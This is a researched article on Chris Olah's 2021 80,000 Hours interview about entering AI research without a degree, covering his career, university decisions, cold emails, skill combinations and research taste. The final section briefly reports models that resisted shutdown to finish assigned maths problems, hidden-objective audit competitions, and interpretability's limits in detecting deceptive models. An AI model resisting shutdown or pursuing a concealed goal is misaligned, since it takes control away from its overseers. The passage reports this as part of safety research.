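# Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without a degree (80,000 Hours Podcast #108, 2021)

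## The interview and Olah's path into AI research

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He works on interpretability, which aims to explain what trained neural networks compute internally and how. He has no undergraduate degree or doctorate. On 11 August 2021, Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris released an interview with him titled *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. It runs for about an hour and a half and is episode 108 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want to spend their careers on the world's most pressing problems. Wiblin, then the organisation's head of research, conducted the interview, and Harris produced it.

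In its episode notes, 80,000 Hours asks whether more people should skip university and devote themselves to a problem they care about, or whether it would be foolhardy to copy such an unusual case. Olah's answer is spread across advice on university, emailing strangers, choosing skills and research problems, and explaining hard ideas. 80,000 Hours reused some of this advice in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from 16 former guests in which three of the 22 segments are Olah's.

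### The companion episode

Olah had never been on a podcast before that summer. Wiblin recorded him over more than one session and split the material into two episodes because there was too much for one. The first, episode 107, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, came out a week earlier and covers his technical work.

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them, each of which has a number called a weight. A computer sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures how far off the answers are, adjusts the weights so that the answers would have been slightly better, and repeats this until the network works. The trained network can label photographs or translate text, but to a human reader it is a very long list of numbers. Olah grants that people argue over what exactly "interpretability"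 means, but he wants to know how these systems accomplish their tasks. He compares a trained network to a program found on the internet that can do things no programmer could make a computer do, and that everyone would surely rush to take apart. On his website, he describes the job as reverse engineering networks "into human understandable algorithms".

In episode 107 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Olah says that by 2021 he and his collaborators understood certain pieces of networks well enough to write the weights themselves. These pieces, called circuits, are groups of neurons and the connections between them. He reports that the same circuits form in networks with different designs and different training images. He says the main downside of the approach is scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the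 largest language models had hundreds of billions.

Episode 107 is also the better source on Anthropic, with a chapter about the company starting a little over two hours in. Episode 108 barely covers it. In his introduction, Wiblin mentions that Olah and several co-workers had recently quit OpenAI to found a lab concerned with the safety of large models, but he does not name the lab, and the conversation soon turns to Olah's life.

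### Leaving university

According to the same introduction, Olah dropped out of college in 2009 to defend a friend against bogus terrorism charges. The year is wrong, and "friend" overstates the relationship.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto, while still in high school. When the G20 summit came to the city, he said, another member was recording where temporary security cameras went up. The police found this suspicious, raided the member's house and mistook his hobby chemistry and electronics lab for a bomb workshop. Olah knew him only slightly.

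Olah can't have left university over this case in 2009, because the Toronto summit took place in June 2010. He was also only about 16 in 2009, since he was 19 in June 2012. A date of 2011 fits much better. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Who is Chris Olah?*, a profile for Fortune, that Olah studied mathematics at the University of Toronto and dropped out after about a year, a year before he won an award in 2012. This also agrees with Olah's own account, in which he went to bail hearings as a first-year student and took what would have been his second year off to attend the trial full time.

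Olah had more free time than the other HackLab members, and he felt it was important to support the accused man when some people were backing away from him. The adults in Olah's life pushed him hard to stay out of it. He took notes in court. He thinks the most useful thing he did was transcribe an interrogation session and put it on YouTube, where the defence lawyers could click on a line of the transcript and jump to that moment in the recording. Even so, he thinks his help only saved the man a little money in legal work. The court acquitted the man of every charge.

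Olah left university because of a court trial, not because he had judged a degree to be a waste of time. Even after the trial, he told people he could still go back.

### From 3D printers to neural networks

During lulls in the court case that lasted for months, Olah worked on 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs. He first designed the printers themselves, then worked with a friend on a startup to make open-source software for designing the objects, because commercial computer-aided design programs were closed and he thought free tools were very important.

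He applied with this project for the Thiel Fellowship, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation for young people who work on their own projects instead of attending university. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012) gives the terms as $100,000 over two years, plus mentoring from entrepreneurs and scientists, for applicants under 20. Olah was one of twenty in the programme's second class. His entry says that he wants to use 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity", and identifies his software as ImplicitCAD, a mathematical approach to computer-aided design meant to make it more affordable. He says it wasn't difficult to decide between returning to university and working on whatever he liked for two years. It helped that the award persuaded the adults who had been against him.

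The hope behind the project was that a printer could print a copy of itself, so printers would spread easily and anything printable could be free to everyone. Olah designed a printable vacuum cleaner and looked into printable microscopes. He now thinks the progress was largely an illusion, because a printer might make about 80% of its own parts, but the remaining parts were the hard ones.

He gave it up after about a year. His main collaborator had dropped out, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had told him over dinner that the project did not seem valuable. He also had a better option, because Michael Nielsen, a writer and scientist he knew in Toronto, was working on a textbook about neural networks and running a seminar series to practise for it. The timing was very lucky, since the field was about to grow quickly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues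 had shown that a deep neural network, one with many layers of neurons, could beat every rival method at recognising images.

Olah says Nielsen then treated him "basically" like one of his graduate students for six months or a year. Olah wasn't enrolled and didn't get a degree, but he had close supervision from an experienced researcher, which is a large part of what a doctoral student gets. His case therefore doesn't prove that research needs no training.

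Olah was drawn in by a puzzle that he says he could not get out of his head. People had tried for years to write programs by hand that do what neural networks do, and had failed. Training produced such programs anyway, and no one knew what was going on inside them. Olah finds this completely backwards. In any other area, he says, you would expect it to be harder to build a system that automatically builds your system than to build the system directly. He wants an answer partly for safety, since looking inside a network may reveal how it could fail, and partly out of curiosity. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had been studying the question for about eight years alongside other work, and many of his early attempts had not gone well.

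### Google Brain and DeepDream

Olah began writing to research groups to ask if he could visit, and gave talks on what he calls some "very modestly interesting results". Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, accepted him as a PhD student, but he did not go. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered him an internship at Google Brain, its deep learning research group, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years. Olah thinks it was among the longest in Google's history, though he has heard it was not the longest.

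Olah was the youngest person there for a while. The other interns were PhD students, and several colleagues had children his age. After he became a full-time employee, PhD students he hoped to befriend addressed him as "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his interns.

Some of Olah's work was on generative models, networks that produce new data such as images. Wiblin's introduction lists TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, among his achievements, but Olah corrects him, saying his own part in it was very minor. Mostly Olah was trying to see what happened inside networks, at a time when very few people were thinking about it. Matthew Zeiler had done some work on this and more or less stopped. Alex Mordvintsev, a colleague at Google, was also working on it and found the first results of what became DeepDream.

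Ordinary training adjusts the network, but DeepDream keeps a trained network fixed and gradually adjusts the image so that the neurons in a chosen layer fire more strongly. Whatever those neurons respond to then spreads across the picture, which produced the many hallucinatory landscapes full of dog-like slugs and psychedelic colours.

Olah heard Mordvintsev give a talk on this, dropped everything else, and became second author of the article that made it public in 2015. He found that the method also worked on a whole category of object. When the team used it to visualise what the network recognised as a barbell, the images included arms attached to the barbell. The network had learned to detect the arm as well. This is a small but real discovery about how a network works, and a score on a labelling test would not have revealed it.

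The fame helped the research less than one might expect. People in the field were excited for a month or two, and psychologists wrote to Olah about the likeness to psychedelic images and offered to work with him, but he never followed up. He regrets that the team didn't yet understand what it had found. He compares it to the time before the microscope, when somebody must have held up a distorted piece of glass and noticed that parts of the view looked bigger. In this comparison, the proper lens was feature visualization, a later refinement that shows much more clearly what a particular part of a network responds to.

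Sources disagree about how long Olah stayed at Google. Wiblin says four years in his introduction and six in the conversation, Olah guesses five-something or maybe six, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives three, counting from 2015. Four seems the best fit. The fellowship began in mid-2012, and the 3D printing took up about a year of it and the work with Nielsen another six to twelve months, so the internship would have started around 2014. He left for OpenAI in 2018.

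Wiblin's introduction also gives the wrong year for the founding of Distill, an online journal for clear, interactive articles on machine learning. He says Olah helped found it in 2018, but Olah (2017) announced it on his blog on 20 March 2017, while he was still at Google. The first few articles were already up, and Olah said he would be co-editor.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Olah thinks his career became "less unusual and therefore less interesting" at about this point. After a few years at Google, he had a strong and, he says, very idiosyncratic idea of how to do interpretability, and he wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted the group to share its work in progress, which scientists call open-notebook science. He discussed this with his manager and Dean, who were both supportive, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it.

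At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team, which did the circuits work discussed in much of episode 107. The team also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and found neurons in it that respond to the same idea in different forms. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had earlier found similar cells in human brains.

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020. Quiroz-Gutierrez counts him among seven employees who left over concerns about AI safety and then founded Anthropic. Another was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Olah had known Amodei since doing his fellowship, when Amodei was a graduate student.

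In June 2026 Olah was Anthropic's interpretability research lead, according to the same profile. The company's interpretability team has since described a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which is the ambition Olah described to Wiblin. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety now or within six to eighteen months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the output may miss more of what is going on inside.

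## Whether to skip university, and how to enter a lab without a degree

Olah thinks the question people ask him most often is whether they should go to university. He told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone who emails him should go. University provides deadlines and exams, and he thinks people often lack the self-discipline to work hard for months without them.

### How to decide

Olah wrote about this decision in an essay on his website in May 2020, and much of it came up again in the interview. He starts by comparing university with a concrete alternative, because a general wish to be somewhere else is much harder to weigh. A student can compare a year of lectures with a year spent on a particular piece of software, with savings to live on and an experienced programmer nearby.

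Olah treats a year away from university as reversible, and he presented the Thiel Fellowship to other people in the same way. This is true only if the student can return, so anyone relying on this argument would need to check their university's rules on leave first.

Olah judges who is likely to do well by whether they have already finished a large project of their own without anyone making them. Many of the Thiel fellows he saw thrive had done this in software, science or a similar field, and some had completed an undergraduate degree before they were 20. The test is sensible because what people have done is a better guide than how determined they feel. Someone who fails it can start a project while still enrolled.

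Olah adds that people must be able to support themselves and need mentors and company. He had the fellowship's money and Nielsen's supervision, but little company his own age.

The essay also suggests looking for people in the field who have succeeded without degrees. In the interview, Olah mentioned Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language model. He thought Radford had no PhD but wasn't sure whether he had an undergraduate degree, so Radford may not be an example of someone who succeeded without any degree. Some professions are much stricter about credentials. Olah says practising law without them won't work, and that he would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree.

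Olah thinks that whether someone chooses a PhD or an industry lab matters much less than which group they join. People deciding between the two should ask how much they would learn from the particular people around them and how good the research environment would be. A PhD often offers more mentorship, but sometimes the lab does.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, give an example of someone who chose a lab over a PhD. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford and got a job as a research engineer at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation. He worked through a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He read one or two a day and reproduced a few of them in code, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. But Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT, so his case shows only that OpenAI would hire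 someone without a doctorate, not that it would hire someone without any degree.

### What it costs

Olah calls immigration an underrated concern. He says almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree, and that his own, an unusual visa for people of "extraordinary ability", does not. This is roughly right, though the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, has long allowed three years of work experience in place of each missing year of study. Someone who never went to university would therefore need about twelve years of experience. The extraordinary-ability visa, the O-1, requires evidence such as prizes, publications or a high salary, which few 20-year-olds have. These rules don't affect Americans, but they were a serious obstacle for Olah, a Canadian who wanted to work in California.

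Not having a visa also made Olah lonelier. During the fellowship he lived in Canada and could only visit the San Francisco Bay Area, so he saw less of the other fellows than he might have. He told 80,000 Hours that university makes friendships and romantic relationships much easier for a young person, and that he didn't understand at the time how much he was giving up.

Lacking a degree seems to have hurt Olah little within machine learning. One university encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him. In his 2020 essay, however, he warns that some groups are penalized more for lacking a degree, so his experience may be a poor guide for them.

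### Why the endorsement mattered more than the money

Olah thinks the Thiel Fellowship's endorsement was worth more to him than the $100,000 that came with it. Wiblin compared it to the way a degree signals that its holder is neither crazy nor irresponsible. Olah partly agreed, but he was thinking more of family than of employers, because an unusual path frightens the people who care about you and an outside endorsement can reassure them.

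Endorsements also help with admissions. An unsigned analysis of five rounds of applications to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people with mentors in AI safety, found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference (MATS, 2026). These references were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of fellows, so an endorsement may do more to get people in than to identify the best researchers.

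The blogger yeedrag (2025), for example, describes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* being rejected by every project at SPAR, a part-time research programme. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by the result and got in touch. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after all.

For someone without a degree, the practical lesson is to look early for a person or programme whose judgement others trust.

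### Does it only work for the very talented?

Wiblin objected that Olah had an awful lot of potential at 20, and that others he had seen thrive without university also seemed bound for success from the start. Olah guessed that self-motivation matters most. He didn't feel qualified to advise people very different from himself, though he could imagine trade school suiting many people who don't want an intellectually demanding career.

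I don't think his guess settles the matter, because of where he was standing when he formed it.

The Thiel fellows Olah watched had all won a competition for gifted teenagers. When everyone in a group is talented, differences in talent can't explain much about who does well, and motivation will look more important than it would among ordinary students.

Survivorship bias is a further problem. Podcasts rarely interview people whose year away was unsuccessful, and nobody in this interview compares people who left university with similar people who stayed. To his credit, Olah advises most people against copying him.

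Olah says it was also easier to get in when he entered the field, around 2013, because it was much smaller and growing very fast for its size. By contrast, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship that lasts about three months, and 126 of them (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the same unsigned analysis.

### How to write to a stranger

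Olah told 80,000 Hours that 99% of the cold emails he gets are terrible. Some people ask him to do their homework, or ask questions they could answer with a minute on Google. He thinks even a polite, well-written email probably won't get a reply if it says the sender is trying to get into machine learning and asks for a half-hour call about it, because the request isn't specific to the recipient.

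The competition is therefore weak, and he says it isn't hard to be the best email he received that week. His method is to:

1. Choose a researcher you would be really excited to work with, ideally one who is a little less famous.
2. Read their work properly. Olah read about five of the person's papers before writing some of his best emails.
3. Connect your interests to theirs, refer to specific papers and ask thoughtful questions.
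4. Keep it to a few paragraphs, less than a page. If it has to be longer, work hardest on the opening.
5. Take as long as it needs. Olah spent a week on several emails that turned out to be important.

One of the emails Olah spent a week on won him a PhD place with Yoshua Bengio, which he turned down. It's odd evidence for the method, because Bengio was already very well known and Olah was responding to his call for students.

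SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives better support for avoiding the most famous people. In autumn 2025 the programme's most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. SPAR also tells applicants to pick projects that match their skills, since mentors often want something quite specific.

In 2021, intelligent remarks about five papers were good evidence that the sender had read them. That part of the advice is now dated, because a language model can write such remarks in seconds. MATS forbids applicants to use a language model for any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and may disqualify those who do, according to its *Autumn 2026*. Reading the papers is still worthwhile, because a good email leads to a conversation in which the sender has to discuss the work unaided.

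### Counting small chances

Most attempts of this kind fail even when they are worth making. Olah has a trick for staying motivated, which he first described in terms of dating. *Micromarriages* (Olah, 2018) defines a micromarriage as a one-in-a-million chance that an action will lead to your getting married, relative to what you would otherwise have done. The term is modelled on the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Olah says he is about 90% joking, but thinks the general idea can help.

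He estimates that the average American gets about 50,000 micromarriages a year between 18 and 35. Almost no one has married by 18, and about 60% of people have by 35. If the same share *h* of the unmarried marries each year, then (1 − *h*)^17 = 0.4, so *h* is about 5%, or 50,000 in a million.

The same unit works for any rare and very valuable outcome, such as an outstanding job. Suppose each good email has a 1% chance of leading to one. That is 10,000 micro-units per email, so a hundred emails add up to a million. There is still a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all hundred fail, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one success. Reaching 90% would take 230 emails. A hundred emails at a week each would take almost two years, so an email that takes a week is worth writing only if its odds are much better than 1%.

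This sum assumes that the attempts are independent, but real ones usually aren't, because the same weak CV goes to everyone. SPAR's figures for autumn 2025 allow a rough check. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance, the 13% would imply about 31% for someone with four applications and 52% for someone with eight. People who applied to more projects were more likely to get a place, but the increase was much smaller than the formula predicts.

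The inputs are also guesses. Wiblin estimated that the chance of meeting a serious partner at a given social event is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, or 1,000 to 10,000 micro-units. Olah replied that many people may meet through friends or online instead. In the Astral Codex Ten post *There's a time for everyone*, Scott Alexander suggests a 50-50 chance after a thousand parties, or about 700 micromarriages a party.

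*Beyond micromarriages* objects that the micromarriage isn't fully analogous to the micromort and is hard to define satisfactorily. It proposes counting additional years of happy marriage instead. The same problem arises with jobs, since an offer can turn out badly, and Olah says you have to specify a "really outstanding" one.

The main benefit for him is emotional. He finds it hard to go to parties where he knows few people, and the count lets him feel that an evening went well even if nothing came of it. The danger is that someone can go on collecting imaginary points for years. If each attempt really had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so by then it would be wise to doubt the 1% estimate.

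### Ways in as of December 2026

Anthropic's formal job requirements leave some room for people without degrees. Anthropic told candidates for a research job advertised online in January 2026 that they did not need formal education credentials, but it also asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". The salary was $315,000 to $340,000, so the experience would presumably have to be substantial.

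Fellowships are a more realistic first step. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives people four months of funded research with a mentor from the company. Anthropic says applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past rounds later took full-time jobs at Anthropic. The programme doesn't solve Olah's visa problem, because Anthropic said in January 2026 that it could not sponsor visas for fellows, who needed their own permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

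MATS accepts people of any nationality and background who will be 18 by the start of the program, and provides J-1 exchange visas for those who come to Berkeley. Few people without a university education seem to apply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts them at about 2% of applicants in each of four successive rounds. In the last of those rounds, they were about 26 of 1,296 applicants, while 28% of applicants had doctorates. If those 26 had been accepted at the average rate for summer 2026, one or two would have got in.

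Applicants now also have to get past a language model before they reach a mentor. In the summer 2026 round, the model screened applications and then helped score them for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the stage where mentors chose among them, MATS reports. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings, according to MATS, so one rejection is fairly weak evidence about a person's ability.

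Some other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal, which runs a similar fellowship, says it usually accepts around 3% of applicants and that comparable programmes accept 1% to 5%. SPAR is less selective and accepted about 18% in the round yeedrag applied to. Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors and three on a work test, and did not get an offer.

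MATS next opens applications on 17 December, for summer 2027. It offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and $24,000 for computing.

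## Choosing skills and research problems

Wiblin asked what others could learn from Olah's unusual career. Olah said the most useful thing he had taken from it was a way of thinking about combinations of skills.

### Combining skills

Many of Olah's early contributions to machine learning were illustrations of complicated ideas. He told 80,000 Hours that for a while he was very plausibly the best person in the world at combining art and machine learning, though he was not an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning. He calls this being on the Pareto frontier of the two skills, meaning nobody else matches or beats you at both. Universities and employers train a lot of people in a few standard sets of skills, and Olah thinks people with other combinations often face much less competition.

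Being on the frontier isn't enough by itself. Imagine ranking a million people by their skill at drawing, which is unrelated to their skill at machine learning. The person in tenth place is on the frontier only if they are better at machine learning than all nine people above them, which has a 1 in 10 chance. For the person in place *k* the chance is 1/*k*, so the expected number of people on the frontier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14. Adding a third unrelated skill raises that number to about 104. Some of these people have nothing useful to offer, since the best artist of the million is on the frontier even if they know nothing about machine learning.

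How much a combination of two skills helps someone stand out depends on how good they are at both. Among a million people, someone who only just makes the top 1% in each of two unrelated skills has about 100 people ahead of them in both (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). To reduce that to one person, they would have to reach the top 0.1% in each, or the top 1% in a third unrelated skill as well. In a field of 10,000 people, the top 1% in two skills is enough, which may be part of why Olah could stand out when machine learning was small.

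These calculations make the strategy look easier than it is, because skills tend to go together. Someone who programs better than you is probably also better than average at mathematics. The advantage can also fade once other people notice that a combination is valuable and start learning both skills.

The idea predates the interview, and John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) explains why so many of these opportunities remain open. With 100 specialties, only 100 people can be the best at one, but there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. (Wentworth gives 10,000 and a million because he counts the same combinations repeatedly, but his argument still holds.) He adds that someone too close to others on the Pareto frontier will be the best choice for very few problems. There also have to be problems worth solving that need the combination, and he doubts there are many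 for table tennis plus sprinting.

In 2007, the cartoonist Scott Adams advised people to get into the top 25% at two or more things. Doing this with two skills wouldn't put anyone near the frontier, since about 62,500 of every million people would be in the top quarter for both. It can still be good advice, because most people who could do a given job better are busy doing something else.

Olah accepts that a combination of skills has to be useful and that choosing one takes some judgement. He recommends combining technical skill with either managing people or communicating. He also thinks web development is underrated among scientists, who tend to reduce their data to summary statistics and line plots when an interactive tool would let them explore it.

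Wiblin objected that people who combine two fields can end up accepted by neither. If you do philosophy of economics, he said, neither the economics department nor the philosophy department sees you as one of its own. Olah replied that he meant something slightly different from interdisciplinary work. His illustrations were a contribution to machine learning, for machine learning researchers, and drawing was just a skill he used to make them. This is a good answer for anyone who can name an existing group that wants the result, but it doesn't help someone whose work belongs to two fields.

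Olah's favourite example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who could solve integrals that his colleagues had failed to solve because he had learned different methods. Olah heard the story from Nielsen and warned that he would probably get it slightly wrong. He said that Feynman used fractional calculus, but according to Feynman's memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he used differentiation under the integral sign, which Feynman learned from a calculus book that his high-school physics teacher gave him.

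The method turns a fixed number in the problem into one that can vary. For example, the integral of (*x*² − 1)/ln *x* from 0 to 1 is awkward because of the logarithm. Replacing the 2 with *a* and differentiating with respect to *a* cancels the logarithm, leaving the integral of *x*^*a*, which is 1/(*a* + 1). Integrating that from *a* = 0 to *a* = 2 gives ln 3. The correct version of the story suits Olah's argument better than the version he told, because Feynman's advantage came from an ordinary textbook method that his colleagues hadn't learned.

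### Taste and technique

Olah divides research skill into taste, which is the ability to pick good problems and good approaches to them, and technique, which is the ability to carry out the work. Technique for a chemist includes handling glassware, while in machine learning it includes training models, programming well and even being quick with a code editor.

To improve technique, Olah recommends pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. Wiblin points out that people who work at computers rarely see how their colleagues work, so someone can miss basic things for years. Olah thinks pairing is the best way to pass on these basics. He mentions Jeff Dean and his Google colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, who pair program all the time.

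Taste is harder to learn because feedback is so slow. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note on his website, explains that it often takes months to test an idea properly, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from. He suggests five exercises, most of which replace these results with quicker but less reliable feedback:

1. Write down a list of research ideas and ask a mentor you respect to rate each from 1 to 10. Discuss the ones where you still disagree after thinking about it.
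2. Notice when other people try ideas you have had, and compare the results with what you expected. It can hurt to see someone else publish your idea, but the feedback is free.
3. Interview researchers about how they choose problems and what their bigger picture is.
4. Read about the history of science, and ask why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Question your own taste and your community's. Ask where each has been wrong in the last few years, and make the best case you can for a neighbouring school that disagrees.

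The second exercise deserves more attention than it gets, because no other exercise uses the actual results of your ideas. Olah told Wiblin that the first is probably the most useful.

He also describes three mistakes people make when choosing problems. Researchers often start on a problem by chance and then can't let go of it, so he suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions as if starting from scratch. Others wait for a perfect problem before they have done any research, and he tells them to help with someone else's project or do a short one of their own. Some PhD students change their ideas to please their supervisor, which leads to compromises and gives them little chance to develop taste. He thinks they should either leave the group or temporarily adopt its interests and look for the best problems within them.

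Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses "taste" more broadly to mean every judgement call in a project, such as whether a strange result is worth following up. He compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. Small decisions often give results within hours or days, so people get better at those first. He tells beginners not to blame themselves if they are slower to learn which projects to choose.

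Nanda adds to Olah's first exercise. He suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking a question and, when the prediction is wrong, repeating the mentor's reasoning in your own words until you understand it. In 2025, he told Wiblin that people entering interpretability should start with tiny two-week projects rather than read 20 papers first. Dropping a project is fine if you are learning. Someone who did two-week projects for a year could get about 25 results instead of a few.

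### How far to trust a mentor's judgement

The most memorable outside judgement Olah received came from Holden Karnofsky, at their dinner in 2012 or 2013. Dario Amodei, who had met Karnofsky by giving part of his student stipend to GiveWell, was also there. Olah told Karnofsky that open-source design tools could help bring 3D printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky replied that the project didn't seem valuable but looked like a great way for Olah to develop skills.

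Olah was annoyed, and it probably took him a few years to agree completely. He no longer remembers Karnofsky's exact argument. He now thinks that the lack of free software wasn't what was holding printers back, and that there were good reasons to doubt they would become cheap and widespread. An outsider can often raise doubts like these without knowing how to build a printer. The conversation took one evening, whereas Olah spent about a year on the project.

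Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher who helped discover that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network, had the opposite experience. In a reply that Olah added to his note, Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov went further and told students not to listen to established researchers, though he admitted that this could be a reason to ignore his own advice.

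Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in what Szegedy says, but warns about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed rarely give advice on research. He adds that researchers mature at different rates. He suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

These are only anecdotes. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton provide some data on how much experienced people agree about research ideas. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other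 pair.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement afterwards was 49%, so discussion didn't help overall. But agreement rose from 59% to 68% where the researcher whose preference was being tested felt strongly confident. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, limited to strongly confident judgements and proposals at least two points apart. Estimated agreement on these is 77%, which would be too optimistic for an ordinary list of ideas because the pairs were chosen where one researcher saw a clear difference.

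Agreement is also different from correctness. Two people who are each right 62% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), so low agreement doesn't prove that their opinions are worthless. And people can agree because they make the same mistake. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which were good.

The test was also hard. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A mentor who knows the student and spends an hour on the list may well do better.

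Even so, someone trying Olah's first exercise with one mentor shouldn't read much into the difference between a 7 and a 6. A two-point gap on the study's scale corresponds to four or five points on his. It makes sense to discuss the ideas with the mentor, then ask how confident they are, and to show the list separately to a second person. Clear writing also matters, since Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 6% because both found it confusing. A further 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment may settle those.

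An AI judge is a worse substitute for the mentor. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and only 48% at low reasoning effort. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Changing the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it had been written for. Anyone who still uses a model should show it each pair in both orders, leave out the question the proposals were written for, and treat its judgment as a weak hint. Asking it for objections is probably more useful than asking for a score, because you can check an objection yourself.

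Sometimes you can test ideas instead of asking for opinions on them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose ways to reduce ten failures in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, and tested the proposals on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Where results can be measured this readily, trying an idea may soon be almost as easy as having someone rate it. Olah's exercises will then matter most for problems that no benchmark covers.

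### Research as a market

Olah also finds it helpful to think of researchers as investors. They put their time into ideas and are rewarded if an idea works and nobody else gets there first. He sees two strategies.

The first is to work on something that everyone agrees is important. Other people would probably get the result eventually, so you mainly contribute speed. Olah considers this valuable because making something very important happen a week or a month sooner can do a lot of good.

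The second is to beat the market by working on something that most researchers undervalue. He says someone might manage this because they care about things that others don't, such as AI safety or animal welfare, or because they have an insight that isn't yet widespread. The first reason requires much less confidence. Researchers in a field can be very good at pursuing their own goals and still neglect yours, but to rely on an insight you have to be right where most experts are wrong. Wiblin similarly said that people who avoid a neglected problem may be correct that it is too hard or doesn't matter.

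Unlike investors, who can check a share's price, researchers have to rely on slow signals such as citations to find out whether they were right. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether language models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste anyway.

Olah bet that people could understand neural networks with enough effort. In 2021 he thought he had found something very valuable, but acknowledged that others might disagree and that "the jury's still a little out".

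He was clearly right that the subject was undervalued. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda. Nanda now thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other AI safety research, partly because many people find the idea of understanding an alien mind romantic.

The work has also produced useful results. Nanda describes competitions at Anthropic in which teams had to find a model's secret objective. The winners used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate concepts. Lisa Schut and Been Kim found new strategic ideas inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Probes, which are simple statistical tests for one concept in a network's activity, detected harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when worded to get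 past the model's usual refusals.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea of fully understanding models. Nanda once hoped for this, but the interview's summary calls that vision "probably dead". He thinks models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, though he says no other method can either. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one.

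Simple methods have often beaten the ambitious ones. Probes are better than sparse autoencoders at finding a concept researchers already know they want. When some models resisted being shut down, Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read their written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. The models stopped resisting when they were told that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and nobody had to examine the network's internals.

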